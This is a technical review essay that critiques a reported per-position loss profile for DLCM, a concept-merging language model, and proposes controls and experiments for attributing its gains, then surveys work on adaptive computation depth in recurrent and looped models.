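The losses on BoolQ and RACE are too small to carry much of an explanation. BoolQ's public validation set has 3,270 questions. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1.47 could easily be chance. (Both models answer the same questions, so the true standard error is probably smaller, but working it out requires their individual answers.)

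Even a real improvement in loss may not improve benchmark scores. In *ConceptMoE*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related model that merges tokens with the same kind of cosine rule. Replacing that rule with a simple linear score lowered the training loss by 0.003, but the average benchmark score fell from 36.4 to 34.4. Removing the connections that let the decoder's attention layers reuse the backbone's output lowered the loss by 0.002, but the score fell to 35.1. The team suspects overfitting in both cases. These losses are averaged over all tokens, and a gain at places 0 to 2 alone would predict even less reliably how well a model answers questions.

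### Which tokens are in each average

Later places contain fewer tokens because only long segments reach them. Suppose that each token independently has a one-quarter probability of starting a new segment. Segment lengths then follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 4, DLCM's main target. A token is at place *i* if it is *i* tokens past the start of its segment, which has probability ¼ · (¾)^*i*. It is at place 16 or later if neither it nor any of the 15 tokens before it starts a segment, which has probability (¾)^16, or 1.0 percent.

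| Places | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 57.8% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 4 to 15 | 30.6% |
| 16 and later | 1.0% |

The right-hand side of the U would therefore be based on about one token in a hundred, and place 19 alone on about one in 950. Qu and colleagues don't give the length of their 600 samples, but if each had 512 tokens, place 19 would have about 325. If the difference between the two models' losses varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the standard error at place 19 would be 0.044. For comparison, learned merging lowered the overall training loss by 0.004 in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments. The profile has no error bars, so readers can't tell which bars differ reliably from zero.

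DLCM's real segment lengths needn't follow a geometric distribution. In the paper's sample passages at ratio 4, though, the longest segment is "a basic drip machine, which was fine, but", which has about ten tokens, so no token in them reaches place 16. Tokens that do must come from unusual stretches of text, in which every token's state stays similar to its neighbour's sixteen times in a row.

A profile can therefore change from place to place simply because the text changes. The invented example below has a thousand segments of three kinds, with an average length of 4.4 tokens. Within each kind, DLCM's advantage or disadvantage is the same at every place.

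| Kind of text | Segments | Tokens in each | ΔL at every place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 900 | 3 | −0.10 |
| Lists of names | 80 | 16 | +0.05 |
| Standard code headers | 20 | 20 | −0.10 |

At places 0 to 2, all thousand segments contribute, and the average is (−90 + 4 − 2)/1000 = −0.088. At places 3 to 15, the prose segments have ended, and the average is (4 − 2)/100 = +0.02. From place 16 on, only the code is left, and the average is −0.10. The plot would show gains at both ends and a small loss in the middle, although DLCM doesn't treat the ends of any segment differently from its middle.

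Something similar could easily happen in the real data. DLCM's training text is half English web pages, a quarter Chinese web pages, 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, and its average segment length differs between these kinds of text. If the validation set has a similar mix, early and late positions contain different proportions of each kind.

Qu and colleagues also interpret the gains from position 16 on as gains at the ends of segments, but they count positions from the start of each segment. Position 16 is the middle of a 33-token segment, while under the geometric assumption 68 percent of segments have already ended by position 3. To measure how well DLCM predicts the ends of segments, they would have to count backwards from each segment's last token.

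Another problem is that one of the two models being compared places the boundaries. Two models could be equally good, with a coin toss deciding for each token which has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 3. If the model that places the boundaries puts them at 30 percent of the tokens it predicted well and 20 percent of those it predicted badly, its average loss at boundaries is 1.8, against 2.2 for the other model. Everywhere else its average loss is 2.07, against 1.93. It then seems to be more accurate at boundaries at the expense of accuracy inside segments, although coin tosses produced all the differences.

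In DLCM, the same encoder states feed both the boundary rule and the predictions, so such a correlation is plausible. It could also be in the opposite direction, which would make DLCM look worse at boundaries than it is.

### Which token is at place 0?

Each loss is associated with two tokens, the one the model predicts and the one it has just read. For example, the text "The cat sat on the mat" can be cut into "The cat", "sat on the" and "mat".

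| Prediction | Place, counting by the predicted token | Place, counting by the token just read |
|---|---|---|
| "sat", after "cat" | 0 | 1 |
| "on", after "sat" | 1 | 0 |
| "the", after "on" | 2 | 1 |
| "mat", after "the" | 0 | 2 |

If the places refer to predicted tokens, place 0 contains the predictions that cross a segment boundary. If they refer to the tokens just read, each of those predictions falls at the place of the preceding segment's last token, which varies with that segment's length. Place 0 then contains predictions of a segment's second token, or of the next segment's first token if the segment has only one. Qu and colleagues describe a place as "the *i*-th token of a concept", which suggests the predicted token. But programs often store a loss at the position from which the model made the prediction, so an off-by-one error is easy to make.

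The choice affects how much help each place gets from the backbone. Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues explain in *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) that in a typical model that merges bytes, only the last byte of a segment can use the backbone's output for that segment. Earlier bytes use the output for the previous segment, a delay they call patch lag. The last byte of one segment predicts the first byte of the next, so when places are counted by the predicted byte, place 0 gets the most recent output. The other places use older output, and the longer the segment, the older it gets.

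DLCM's boundary rule compares each token with the one before it, so when DLCM generates text, it can't place a boundary before "mat" until it has generated "mat". The first prediction that can use the completed segment "sat on the" is therefore the one after "mat".

During an evaluation, however, the program has the whole text and can compute all the boundaries in advance. If it gives the finished segment's vector to the token "the", it also reveals that the next token starts a new segment. That would rule out many continuations and could lower the loss at place 0, where DLCM shows a gain. The paper's equations don't exclude this.

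### Could a segment reveal its own tokens?

A more serious leak could come from DLCM's printed attention rule, which lets a token attend to its own segment's average. Suppose a segment has two tokens with states (2, 0) and (0, 4), so their average is (1, 2). At the first token, the model already has (2, 0), so it could double the average and subtract (2, 0) to get (0, 4), the state of the token it is supposed to predict. In DLCM the average goes through the backbone first, so recovering the second token's state would take more than a subtraction, but training would strongly reward any way of doing it.

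Such a leak would reach every token except the first of each segment, so the model would have very low losses, far below the baseline's, at places 1 and later, counted by the predicted token. But DLCM's reported losses at places 4 to 15 are mixed, and some are worse than the baseline's. The code that produced the profile therefore almost certainly doesn't follow the printed rule.

Hourglass, an earlier model from *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2021), merges fixed groups of *k* tokens. It prevents the leak by shifting the sequence to the right before merging. Every transformer of this kind already shifts its input by one position so that it predicts each token from earlier ones, and Hourglass shifts it by another *k* − 1.

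One of the paper's examples uses the text A#AB#BC#C and groups of three. Together, the two shifts move the text three positions, giving 000A#AB#B, where 0 is an empty position. The groups are 000, A#A and B#B. The model uses the empty group to predict the first three symbols and A#A to predict the next three, so no group contains a symbol that it helps to predict. If the extra shift were one position instead of two, the first group would be 00A, and the model would receive the first letter of the text while predicting it.

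DLCM can't use a fixed shift because its segments vary in length, and neither can ConceptMoE. Huang and colleagues write that ConceptMoE prevents leaks in the step that returns backbone outputs to the tokens. In their equations, each output goes to the tokens from one boundary up to the next. This leaks if the merged vector covers the tokens from the boundary onward, but not if it covers those up to and including the boundary token. Their claim therefore holds only if the boundary token is the last in its group. If DLCM's code follows the same convention, the token at position 0 ends a segment instead of starting one, and it would be wrong to describe the profile as "gains at the start of a concept".

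### Are the two models comparable?

Qu and colleagues call the baseline in their benchmark comparison "parameter-matched", but it has 1.3 billion parameters and DLCM has 2.3 billion. For the profile of loss by position, they write that both models use the same backbone architecture with 1.3 billion parameters. If that is DLCM's total size, DLCM probably did less computation per token than the baseline, because most of its parameters run once per segment. If DLCM had its usual 2.3 billion parameters, it was larger than the baseline. The team attributes any difference in the profile to compression and the changes in architecture, but this is justified only if the models are otherwise equal.

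Larger models can improve more on some tokens than on others, so a plain transformer with 2.3 billion parameters might show an uneven profile compared with one with 1.3 billion, even with no merging in either model.

Huang and colleagues, five of whom also worked on DLCM, criticize the DLCM comparison on these grounds. They avoided the problem by building ConceptMoE as a mixture of experts, which let them change the number of active parameters without changing the total. They matched total parameters and computation, apart from part of the attention, and used segments of about 1.8 tokens. Merging raised the average benchmark score from 35.6 to 36.4 in a smaller model and from 50.0 to 50.9 in a larger one, and lowered training loss by 0.003 and 0.006 respectively. If merging has so small an effect on average loss, a profile needs very precise measurements to show where the effect occurs.

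The result of a comparison also depends on whether the models get the same training data or the same training compute. Zheng and colleagues tested a method that runs the backbone extra times inside a segment, where the next byte is uncertain. Adding it to their version of H-Net lowered the loss from 0.6422 to 0.6382 bits per byte when both models trained on the same data. But the extra runs raised training compute by a factor of 1.41, and with equal training compute, the model with the extra runs did worse. The team trained each model only once.

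*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) sets out a cleaner comparison between a model that works on four-byte segments and an ordinary token-based transformer. Both have about 350 million parameters and the same depth and width. They read the same ten billion bytes in the same order, and their learning rates depend on the number of bytes read. Their computation differs by about 2 percent, in favor of the byte model.

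### Profiles from models with fixed segments

Some models cut text into segments of equal length regardless of content. Their loss profiles avoid most of the selection problems because every position in a segment has the same number of tokens and, on average, the same kind of text.

*MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) describes a byte-level model in which a large network runs once per segment and a small one predicts the bytes within it. The team found that the loss rose towards the end of each segment. To reduce it, they ran the model twice on the same text, shifting the segments by half their length the second time, and kept only the predictions from the first half of each segment, which together cover every byte. This lowered the loss on a collection of old books from 0.9079 to 0.8926 bits per byte but took twice the computation.

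Those two numbers give a rough profile of loss by position. The combined result uses only first-half positions and averages 0.8926. The ordinary result averages both halves, so the second half must average about 0.923, which is 0.03 bits worse. Yu and colleagues used the offset to improve predictions, but it also works as a control because it changes each byte's position without changing the text, so differences in the text can't explain the gap.

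The Block Transformer merges blocks of ordinary tokens, usually four at a time. *Block Transformer* (Ho, Bae et al., 2024) reports that the model's loss typically forms a U across positions in a block, with the highest loss at the ends. DLCM's U is different because it shows DLCM's advantage over a baseline model, not its loss. If DLCM's loss followed the Block Transformer's pattern and the baseline's loss were flat, DLCM would compare worst with the baseline at both ends.

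Ho and colleagues also varied how they divided a fixed number of parameters between the network that processes whole blocks and the one that predicts tokens within a block. Enlarging the block network lowered the loss at the first position in a block, as did shortening the blocks. Enlarging the token network lowered the loss at later positions. These comparisons are more informative than a single profile because the team changed one thing at a time. However, they don't help explain DLCM's gains from position 16 on, because the longest blocks in the study had eight tokens.

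### Controls for a sound profile

Several checks would make DLCM's profile easier to interpret, and most of them need no new training:

- Show the number of tokens behind each average, with error bars from resampling whole documents, since tokens from one document resemble each other.
- Plot segments of different lengths separately, and count places from the end as well as from the start. In the invented example with three kinds of text, the separate plots would all be flat.
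- Compare tokens that are equally hard according to a third model. Using the surprisal of either compared model would bring back the coin-toss problem.
- Group the same losses by boundaries that DLCM didn't choose, such as phrase boundaries marked by linguists, or DLCM's own boundaries shifted along the text.
- Compare two plain transformers of different sizes, using DLCM's boundaries. If their profile has the same shape, merging isn't needed to explain it.
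- Train several copies of each model with matched parameters and, separately, with matched computation.
- Test for leaks by computing each prediction twice, once with the full text loaded and once with only the text up to that point. The two probabilities should agree, apart from rounding.

The most direct control is to move the boundaries without changing the text. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) does this with a one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer. It measures "boundary dependence", the change in the model's own loss when a segment start is added or removed. The test texts include worked solutions to school mathematics problems, where the number after an equals sign has to be calculated.

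With segment starts at 10 percent of bytes, the model's usual entropy rule put a start at only 16 percent of the calculated results, and the model got 19.0 percent of the results exactly right. Putting a start after every equals sign, with the same total number of segments, raised accuracy to 51.8 percent. The position of the boundaries clearly affected the predictions, because the model and the text were the same in both conditions. DLCM's profile compares different tokens at different places, so it can't separate the effect of a boundary from the effect of the kind of text where DLCM puts one.

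## What can a loss profile say about the mechanism behind it?

Suppose a team repeats DLCM's loss profile with every control in place and finds that the model predicts better than an ordinary transformer at boundaries and worse inside segments. The team would know where merging helps but not why, because at least four mechanisms could produce this pattern.

### Four explanations for one profile

The simplest explanation for gains at boundaries is extra capacity. A large backbone can barely improve the prediction of a token that already has a probability of 0.99, so its gains will be mostly on less certain tokens. If boundaries tend to fall where the text is uncertain, the gains will appear there even if the boundaries contribute nothing. In that case, moving the boundaries wouldn't move the gains, and a plain transformer with as many parameters would improve on the same tokens.

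Patch lag, in which the backbone's output becomes outdated over the course of a segment, would produce the same loss profile. If patch lag is the mechanism, the boundaries themselves cause the gains, so moving the boundaries should move the gains too. Running the backbone more often inside segments should also reduce the losses there.

Pooling, which turns several hidden states into one vector, could also cause the losses by erasing detail, such as which of two names came first. But a model can't use a segment's vector until the segment is complete, so pooling a segment can only harm predictions after that segment. For pooling to cause losses inside segments, the tokens there would have to depend more than boundary tokens on the exact wording of earlier segments. That is plausible, since the middle of a name or quotation often repeats earlier text. The decoder in *Dynamic Large Concept Models*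 also receives each token's own encoder state, so some of the detail survives outside the backbone. If pooling causes the losses, vectors that keep more detail should reduce them without any change to the boundaries.

Finally, training may have improved predictions for some types of token at the expense of others, since the encoder and decoder use the same weights at every position. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a deliberate version of this, a method called HAPAX that ignores the training loss on tokens that a model could predict by copying from an earlier match in the text. This excludes 31.7 percent of tokens (13.2 of 41.7 billion) and reduces the pressure to learn copying without changing the architecture. Merging might have a similar effect by accident, since it changes which predictions are easy to improve. If so, the same types of token would still be predicted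 better or worse after the boundaries moved, and much of the difference would remain even if the decoder lost access to the backbone.

One experiment by Zheng and colleagues helps separate patch lag from pooling. They added their extra backbone runs to a model with fixed segments of 16 bytes. Later segments couldn't attend to the results of these runs, so the backbone's record of earlier text was as compressed as before. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests still rose from 48.0 to 54.2 percent, about the same as the 54.1 percent of a model that merged nothing.

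The detail lost in pooling evidently did little harm there. Sixteen bytes is about four ordinary tokens, which is close to DLCM's main setting. However, that model pools with attention, and DLCM's plain averages may lose more detail. The extra runs also added computation, so the result doesn't rule out capacity as an explanation.

A comparison by Huang and colleagues is harder to interpret because its result fits both patch lag and pooling. With the same target of two tokens per segment, learned segments ended training with a loss about 0.014 lower than fixed two-token segments, so boundary placement mattered. But a well-placed boundary can help by running the backbone at the right moment, and also by keeping dissimilar tokens out of the same vector.

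### The credit problem

A loss profile records each loss at the position where the model made the prediction, but the computation behind that prediction may have happened much earlier. A backbone run at the end of "The meeting is on Tuesday" may not help predict the next word and still supply the answer to "When is the meeting?" two pages later. Training adjusts the computation at position *i* to reduce the total *L_i + L_{i+1} + … + L_n*, where *L_i* is the loss at position *i* and *n* is the last position, but the profile shows only *L_i* at that position.

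A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features that people can try to name, then rebuilds the state from that list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that in most layers of GPT-2 small, an ordinary transformer, hidden states at the first position of a text are more than ten times as large as those elsewhere. Their autoencoder rebuilt these large states with an unusually small relative error, but when the model used the rebuilt states, its predictions worsened more at the first position than at other positions.

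The team hypothesizes that the large component matters for the loss on other tokens but not for the first position's own prediction. Earlier work had found that later tokens use the first position as a default target for their attention. If so, most of the huge vector would serve other tokens, and a small relative error in it could still swamp the small part used for the first position's own prediction. The loss at the first position would not show that the rest of the vector serves other tokens.

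Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways that computation at one position can help later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what the current prediction needs, and later positions happen to benefit.

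To tell pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the team trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position can't influence the hidden states computed at earlier positions. This training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching. On an artificial task designed to require preparation, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003 in one setting, while myopic training reached 1.03, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero.

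On real text, the difference was small:

| GPT-2 with 124 million parameters | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit at this size. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. When Wu and colleagues plotted loss by position, the myopic model had lower loss than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but it fell behind as the text went on. This profile is evidence for a mechanism because the two models differed only in whether training rewarded preparing for later tokens.

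Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Model size can't explain the larger gap, since Wu and colleagues found more pre-caching in larger models. Wu and colleagues still train the weights that prepare earlier hidden states for attention, but as Rofin and colleagues describe their method, those weights get no training signal from attention to earlier tokens. This difference may account for part of the larger gap.

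Rofin and colleagues also offer a way to measure where a feature's effects fall in a finished model. They remove the feature at one position and compute

*Q = (total change in all later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)*

A high *Q* means that the feature mostly helps predict later tokens. In Google's Gemma 2, features related to code and other formal text were more likely than others to have a very high or very low *Q*. The features most useful for guessing tokens several places ahead tended to have a low *Q*, which again favors breadcrumbs over planning. The same ratio would be useful for segment vectors, because it would show how much of a backbone run's benefit falls outside the position that the profile measures.

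*Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* reports a case in which a boundary in a model that merges bytes seems to bring a benefit somewhere other than at the boundary itself. The paper compares two models with 1.1 million parameters, trained on worked mathematics problems, with segment starts at about 10 percent of bytes. One model placed segment starts by entropy and the other by boundary dependence. Neither placed a segment start at the final answer, yet the entropy model got 10.4 percent of final answers right and the boundary-dependence model got 67.4 percent.

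The second model did start segments at many of the intermediate results, and those earlier boundaries probably helped because the final answer usually repeats these results. But the models also have different weights, since each trained with its own rule, so the experiment can't show that particular boundaries caused the whole gain.

### The induction-head precedent

Researchers have worked from a loss difference to a mechanism before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured how much better models predict late in a text than early in it:

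*score = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token*

In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats early in training. It jumped to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.)

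At the same time, the models developed induction heads. An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". This normally takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer first has to copy information about each token to the position after it.

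The timing suggested a link but couldn't establish one. Olsson and colleagues note that models might have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They therefore changed the architecture. Attention decides where to look by comparing the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and in the modified models each key is a learned mixture of two neighbors:

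*new k_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}*

Here *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The mixture gives a single layer the information about the previous token that induction needs. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump for the first time, and deeper models showed it earlier.

The team also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all of the score came from induction heads. The evidence was only suggestive for small models with feed-forward networks, and the team removed no heads from the largest models. These partial results took 34 models and more than 50,000 head removals, even though the team started from a much simpler profile than DLCM's.

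Even then, the score was a poor measure of the ability many researchers were interested in, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on new tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place.

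In all but the smallest models, the order was reversed for the loss difference between early and late tokens, with induction heads mattering more. DLCM's designers use its loss profile to explain its scores on reasoning tests, but its gains at boundaries could be just as weakly related to those scores.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of evidence. It compares an ordinary 36-layer model with a looped model, which repeats a block of eight layers, and a grown model, which gained depth during training by duplicating layers. Loss fell more between early and late tokens in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. The looped model's larger drop was partly due to its higher starting loss, and its loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of the text.

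The team then disabled 9 percent of the heads and plotted the damage by position. The damage from disabling function-vector heads soon leveled off, while the damage from disabling induction heads kept growing with position, and grew more in the looped and grown models than in the ordinary one. Disabling the heads gave a separate profile for each mechanism, which a plot of the loss alone can't provide.

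### Uses of a profile

A loss profile can rule out mechanisms that would produce a different shape. Patch lag, for example, should make predictions worse the farther they are from the last backbone output. If DLCM's reported gains from place 16 onward were real, patch lag couldn't be the whole explanation, because the output is oldest there.

Loss profiles also help locate an effect, but the same number can support different conclusions. Neitemeier and colleagues track the loss on the first byte of each segment during training. They interpret a higher loss as a sign that boundaries have moved to bytes that are harder to predict, whereas someone comparing two models at fixed positions would interpret it as worse prediction.

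Once researchers know where an effect occurs, they can intervene there. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* removed the segment start at the final answer in a one-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 97.0 to 78.3 percent. An average over the whole text would hardly change, because the answer is only a few bytes long.

### An experiment that could decide between the explanations

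The experiment needs a model that merges tokens and enough access to change its internal states. It would have five steps.

1. Train the merging model and the plain transformers that a sound profile needs, one matched in parameters and one in computation.
2. Group the test tokens by type and difficulty, and keep the groups fixed throughout.
3. Move the boundaries while keeping the text, the number of segments and their lengths the same. One version shifts the whole pattern along the text and another puts the segment lengths in random order. Repeat this after a short period of training with the new boundaries, so that the model is used to them.
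4. Remove the backbone's contribution at chosen tokens by replacing its output with an average output. Measure the change at each of those tokens and at every later one, then do the same at an equal number of random places.
5. Swap segment vectors between two texts that differ in one word, such as "The parcel weighs four kilos" and "The parcel weighs nine kilos". Then test whether later predictions about the weight move toward nine.

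Without the extra training in step 3, a model may do badly with moved boundaries simply because they are unfamiliar. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* tested for this by adapting its model to a budget of 10 percent of bytes. After that, the model still got only 32.9 percent of computed results exactly right with entropy-based boundaries, compared with 72.7 percent under a rule that used boundary dependence, so unfamiliarity explained little of the gap.

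Step 3 also has to cover the whole text, because adding a boundary in one place means removing one elsewhere. In the unadapted model, placing boundaries by boundary dependence alone raised accuracy on computed results to 67.8 percent but lowered accuracy on final answers from 51.4 to 4.8 percent.

Step 4 needs random places as a control because almost any removal does some damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same kind of control for attention heads, removing the most induction-like ones and then an equal number at random.

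The four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Boundaries moved | Backbone output removed | Segment vector swapped | Compared with a plain model of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capacity | Gains stay on uncertain tokens | Gains disappear | Predictions follow the new word | Gains disappear |
| Patch lag | Gains move with the boundaries | Gains disappear | Predictions follow the new word | Losses inside segments remain |
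| Pooling | Losses depend on which words share a vector | Losses inside segments grow little | Predictions hardly change | Losses inside segments remain |
| Shifted training | Gains and losses stay on the same types of token | Much of the difference remains | No clear prediction | Gains and losses remain |

If the swap doesn't change the predictions, pooling may have erased the number, or the decoder may be getting "four" from the encoder, which still receives the original text. Testing whether the number can be decoded from the segment vector would help distinguish these explanations.

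Several mechanisms may act together. Suppose the gain at the old boundary tokens is 0.10 bits, and after the boundaries move, 0.03 bits remain there and 0.07 bits appear at the new boundaries. The effects of capacity and patch lag may not simply add up, so this split doesn't show that capacity caused 30 percent of the gain and patch lag 70 percent. In *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, a segment start made a large difference before values that the model could calculate, but it added only 1 to 3 points for copied names and values and gave no detectable gain for values that the model couldn't calculate. A new backbone run seems to help only where it has something useful to compute, so the experiment should move boundaries to several kinds of places and report the results for each kind separately.

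A small version would be cheap, since the same paper reports training 28 models, with 1.1 to 54 million parameters, on one rented GPU for about $19. But boundary dependence had no detectable advantage over entropy at the smallest size, while at the largest it got 35.9 percent of computed results right, compared with 13.9 percent for entropy. A null result from very small models would therefore be weak evidence about large ones.

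## Do models spend more computation on harder tokens?

For a model with a halting gate, the allocation record lists each token's halting depth, which is the number of steps the model ran on that token. If depth rose with difficulty, people could find the hard parts of a text by reading the list, an idea slightly older than the transformer.

### Adaptive Computation Time

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) studies recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state vector from each item to the next. Adaptive Computation Time (ACT) lets the network update its state several times before reading the next item. After each update, a halting unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state. The network moves on once these numbers sum to at least 0.99.

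Suppose the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Their running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops after three updates. The first two states get weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the last state gets the remaining 0.2. The network carries forward the weighted average *0.3·s₁ + 0.5·s₂ + 0.2·s₃*, where each *s* is the state after one update.

Training adds the penalty *τ(N + R)* to the loss to discourage needless updates. *N* is the number of updates, *R* is the weight of the last state, and *τ* sets how strongly computation is penalized. In the example, the penalty is 3.2*τ*. Training can't adjust *N* directly because *N* changes in whole steps, but it can shrink *R* by raising the earlier halting numbers until the network stops one update sooner.

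On artificial tasks, networks often used more updates on harder inputs. In one task, networks had to determine whether a list of up to 64 digits contained an odd number of ones. Without ACT, they got almost 40 percent of the lists wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and low penalties, the average error fell below 5 percent, and in the more successful networks the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits. When the penalty was too high, networks used about the same number of updates for every list and made more mistakes on long ones. On a logic task, however, some networks used more than ten updates on the easiest inputs, which contained a single logical operation.

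Graves also trained networks to predict Wikipedia text one byte at a time. They paused at the spaces between words, and for longer at commas and full stops. Surprisal can't explain the longer pauses, because the character after a comma or full stop is nearly always a space. Graves speculated that the networks were using the time to predict the next word or clause, and suggested that ACT could reveal boundaries in other kinds of sequence. The networks didn't slow down in ID numbers, whose digits are very hard to predict but don't get easier with more computation. (H-Net and SOMBRERO, by contrast, spent extra computation on random numbers.)

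However, ACT made little difference to the quality of the Wikipedia predictions, and the two passages that Graves printed came from a single network. A follow-up, *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), repeated every input a fixed number of times and matched or beat ACT on the tasks it tested. Networks benefited from repetition on those tasks, but the number of repetitions didn't need to vary between inputs.

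More recent models show the opposite pattern at spaces. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured how many loops a small looped transformer needed before its prediction stopped changing. Whitespace tokens needed the fewest loops and content words the most. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* reports the same pattern in routers trained on Shakespeare's text and interprets it as a sign that they respond to difficulty. But the computation at a space is used to predict the first letter of the next word, which is hard to predict.

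The difference in architecture could matter, because a recurrent network must store everything that later characters need in one state, while a transformer can attend to earlier positions. Extra computation at a space may therefore help a recurrent network with the whole next word. Without an independent measure of difficulty, though, either pattern of computation can seem sensible.

In the Shakespeare study, a tiny model trained to copy ten symbols had gates that let through 34 percent of the later layers' updates on average, compared with 73 percent for another model trained to sort them. This is as expected, since sorting takes more work than copying, but comparing two separately trained models shows nothing about individual tokens. The gates also reduced computation on Shakespeare by about 20 percent when training included no penalty for computation. The study suggests that they were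 suppressing noisy or redundant updates. If so, a token may get little computation because more would have made its prediction worse.

### Why ordinary text can't settle the question

No one knows how much computation a given word of ordinary text requires. Surprisal is a convenient substitute, but it doesn't show how much more computation would improve a prediction. This invented example gives the surprisal of three tokens, in bits, after each of four steps:

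| Token to predict | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "much" after "Thank you very" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A digit in a random ID number | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| "43" after "17 + 26 =" | 6.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

An efficient gate would give three steps to the sum and one to each of the other tokens, even though the ID digit has by far the highest final surprisal. Judging this gate by the correlation between depth and final surprisal would make it seem to work badly.

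Even a full table of this kind wouldn't settle every case. If the sum were too hard for the model, the sum's surprisal might stay near 6 bits throughout, just as the ID digit's stays at 3.3. The table wouldn't show that only the sum could have been computed.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a model whose gate barely tracks how much each token benefits from computation. The model repeats a block six times for every token, and the gate controls how much each step writes into the state. The paper sorts tokens into ten groups by their loss before the first repeat. Over the six steps, the loss fell by 0.49 nats in the easiest group and 5.02 nats in the hardest. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a token with a loss of half a nat can't improve by five. The correlation between the gate's value and the token's loss was only −0.07 to −0.04, which means the model wrote slightly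 more for harder tokens.

### Tasks with known difficulty

Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, avoided this problem with tasks whose difficulty they could set. They built two versions of a small looped transformer called ANIRA. In the early version, a small network uses each token's state before the first repeat to set how many repeats the token gets. In the step-by-step version, the network uses the state after every repeat to compute a probability of stopping there, and the token stops once the total probability reaches one half. A stopped token's state is frozen, but other tokens can still attend to it. Training rewards correct answers, penalizes repeats, and gives the model no information about difficulty.

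The main tasks were:

- **Modular arithmetic.** The model evaluates expressions such as "+ × 3 4 5", which means 3 × 4 + 5, with all arithmetic modulo 23. Difficulty is the number of operations, from 3 to 16 in training.
- **Dependencies.** The model receives a graph of 3 to 30 items, some of which depend on others, and lists everything that a chosen item depends on. Difficulty is the number of items.
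- **Classic algorithms.** The model solves 23 kinds of problem, such as sorting and finding shortest paths. Difficulty is the size of the input.
- **An artificial language.** The model predicts strings generated by a formal grammar. There is no single setting for difficulty, so the team ran a parser on the strings and measured its work at each token.

In the arithmetic, dependency and algorithm tasks, both versions used more depth on harder problems. For the artificial language, the team computed rank correlations between depth and the parser's work:

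| Measure of the parser's work | Early version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Partial analyses kept open (parse-space expansion) | +0.67 | +0.46 |
| Phrases completed at this token (parse convergence) | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Additions | +0.62 | +0.46 |
| Multiplications | +0.65 | +0.49 |

The correlations have the signs one would expect if depth increased with the parser's work. However, parse-space expansion counts analyses that start anywhere earlier in the string, so it probably tends to grow along the string, as does the number of operations. Depth that increased only with position would produce some of the same correlation, and Moosa and colleagues report no control for position.

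The dependency task shows more directly what each version responds to. A standard way to solve it is depth-first search, which follows one chain of dependencies to its end before returning to the next. For each token of a correct answer, the team worked out what state such a search would be in. They then fitted a linear model of depth that controlled for the size of the graph. The coefficients are the change in depth for each additional unit of a feature:

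| Feature | Early version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Items that depend on the current one | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Depth of the search | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Items waiting in the search | +0.047 | +0.171 |
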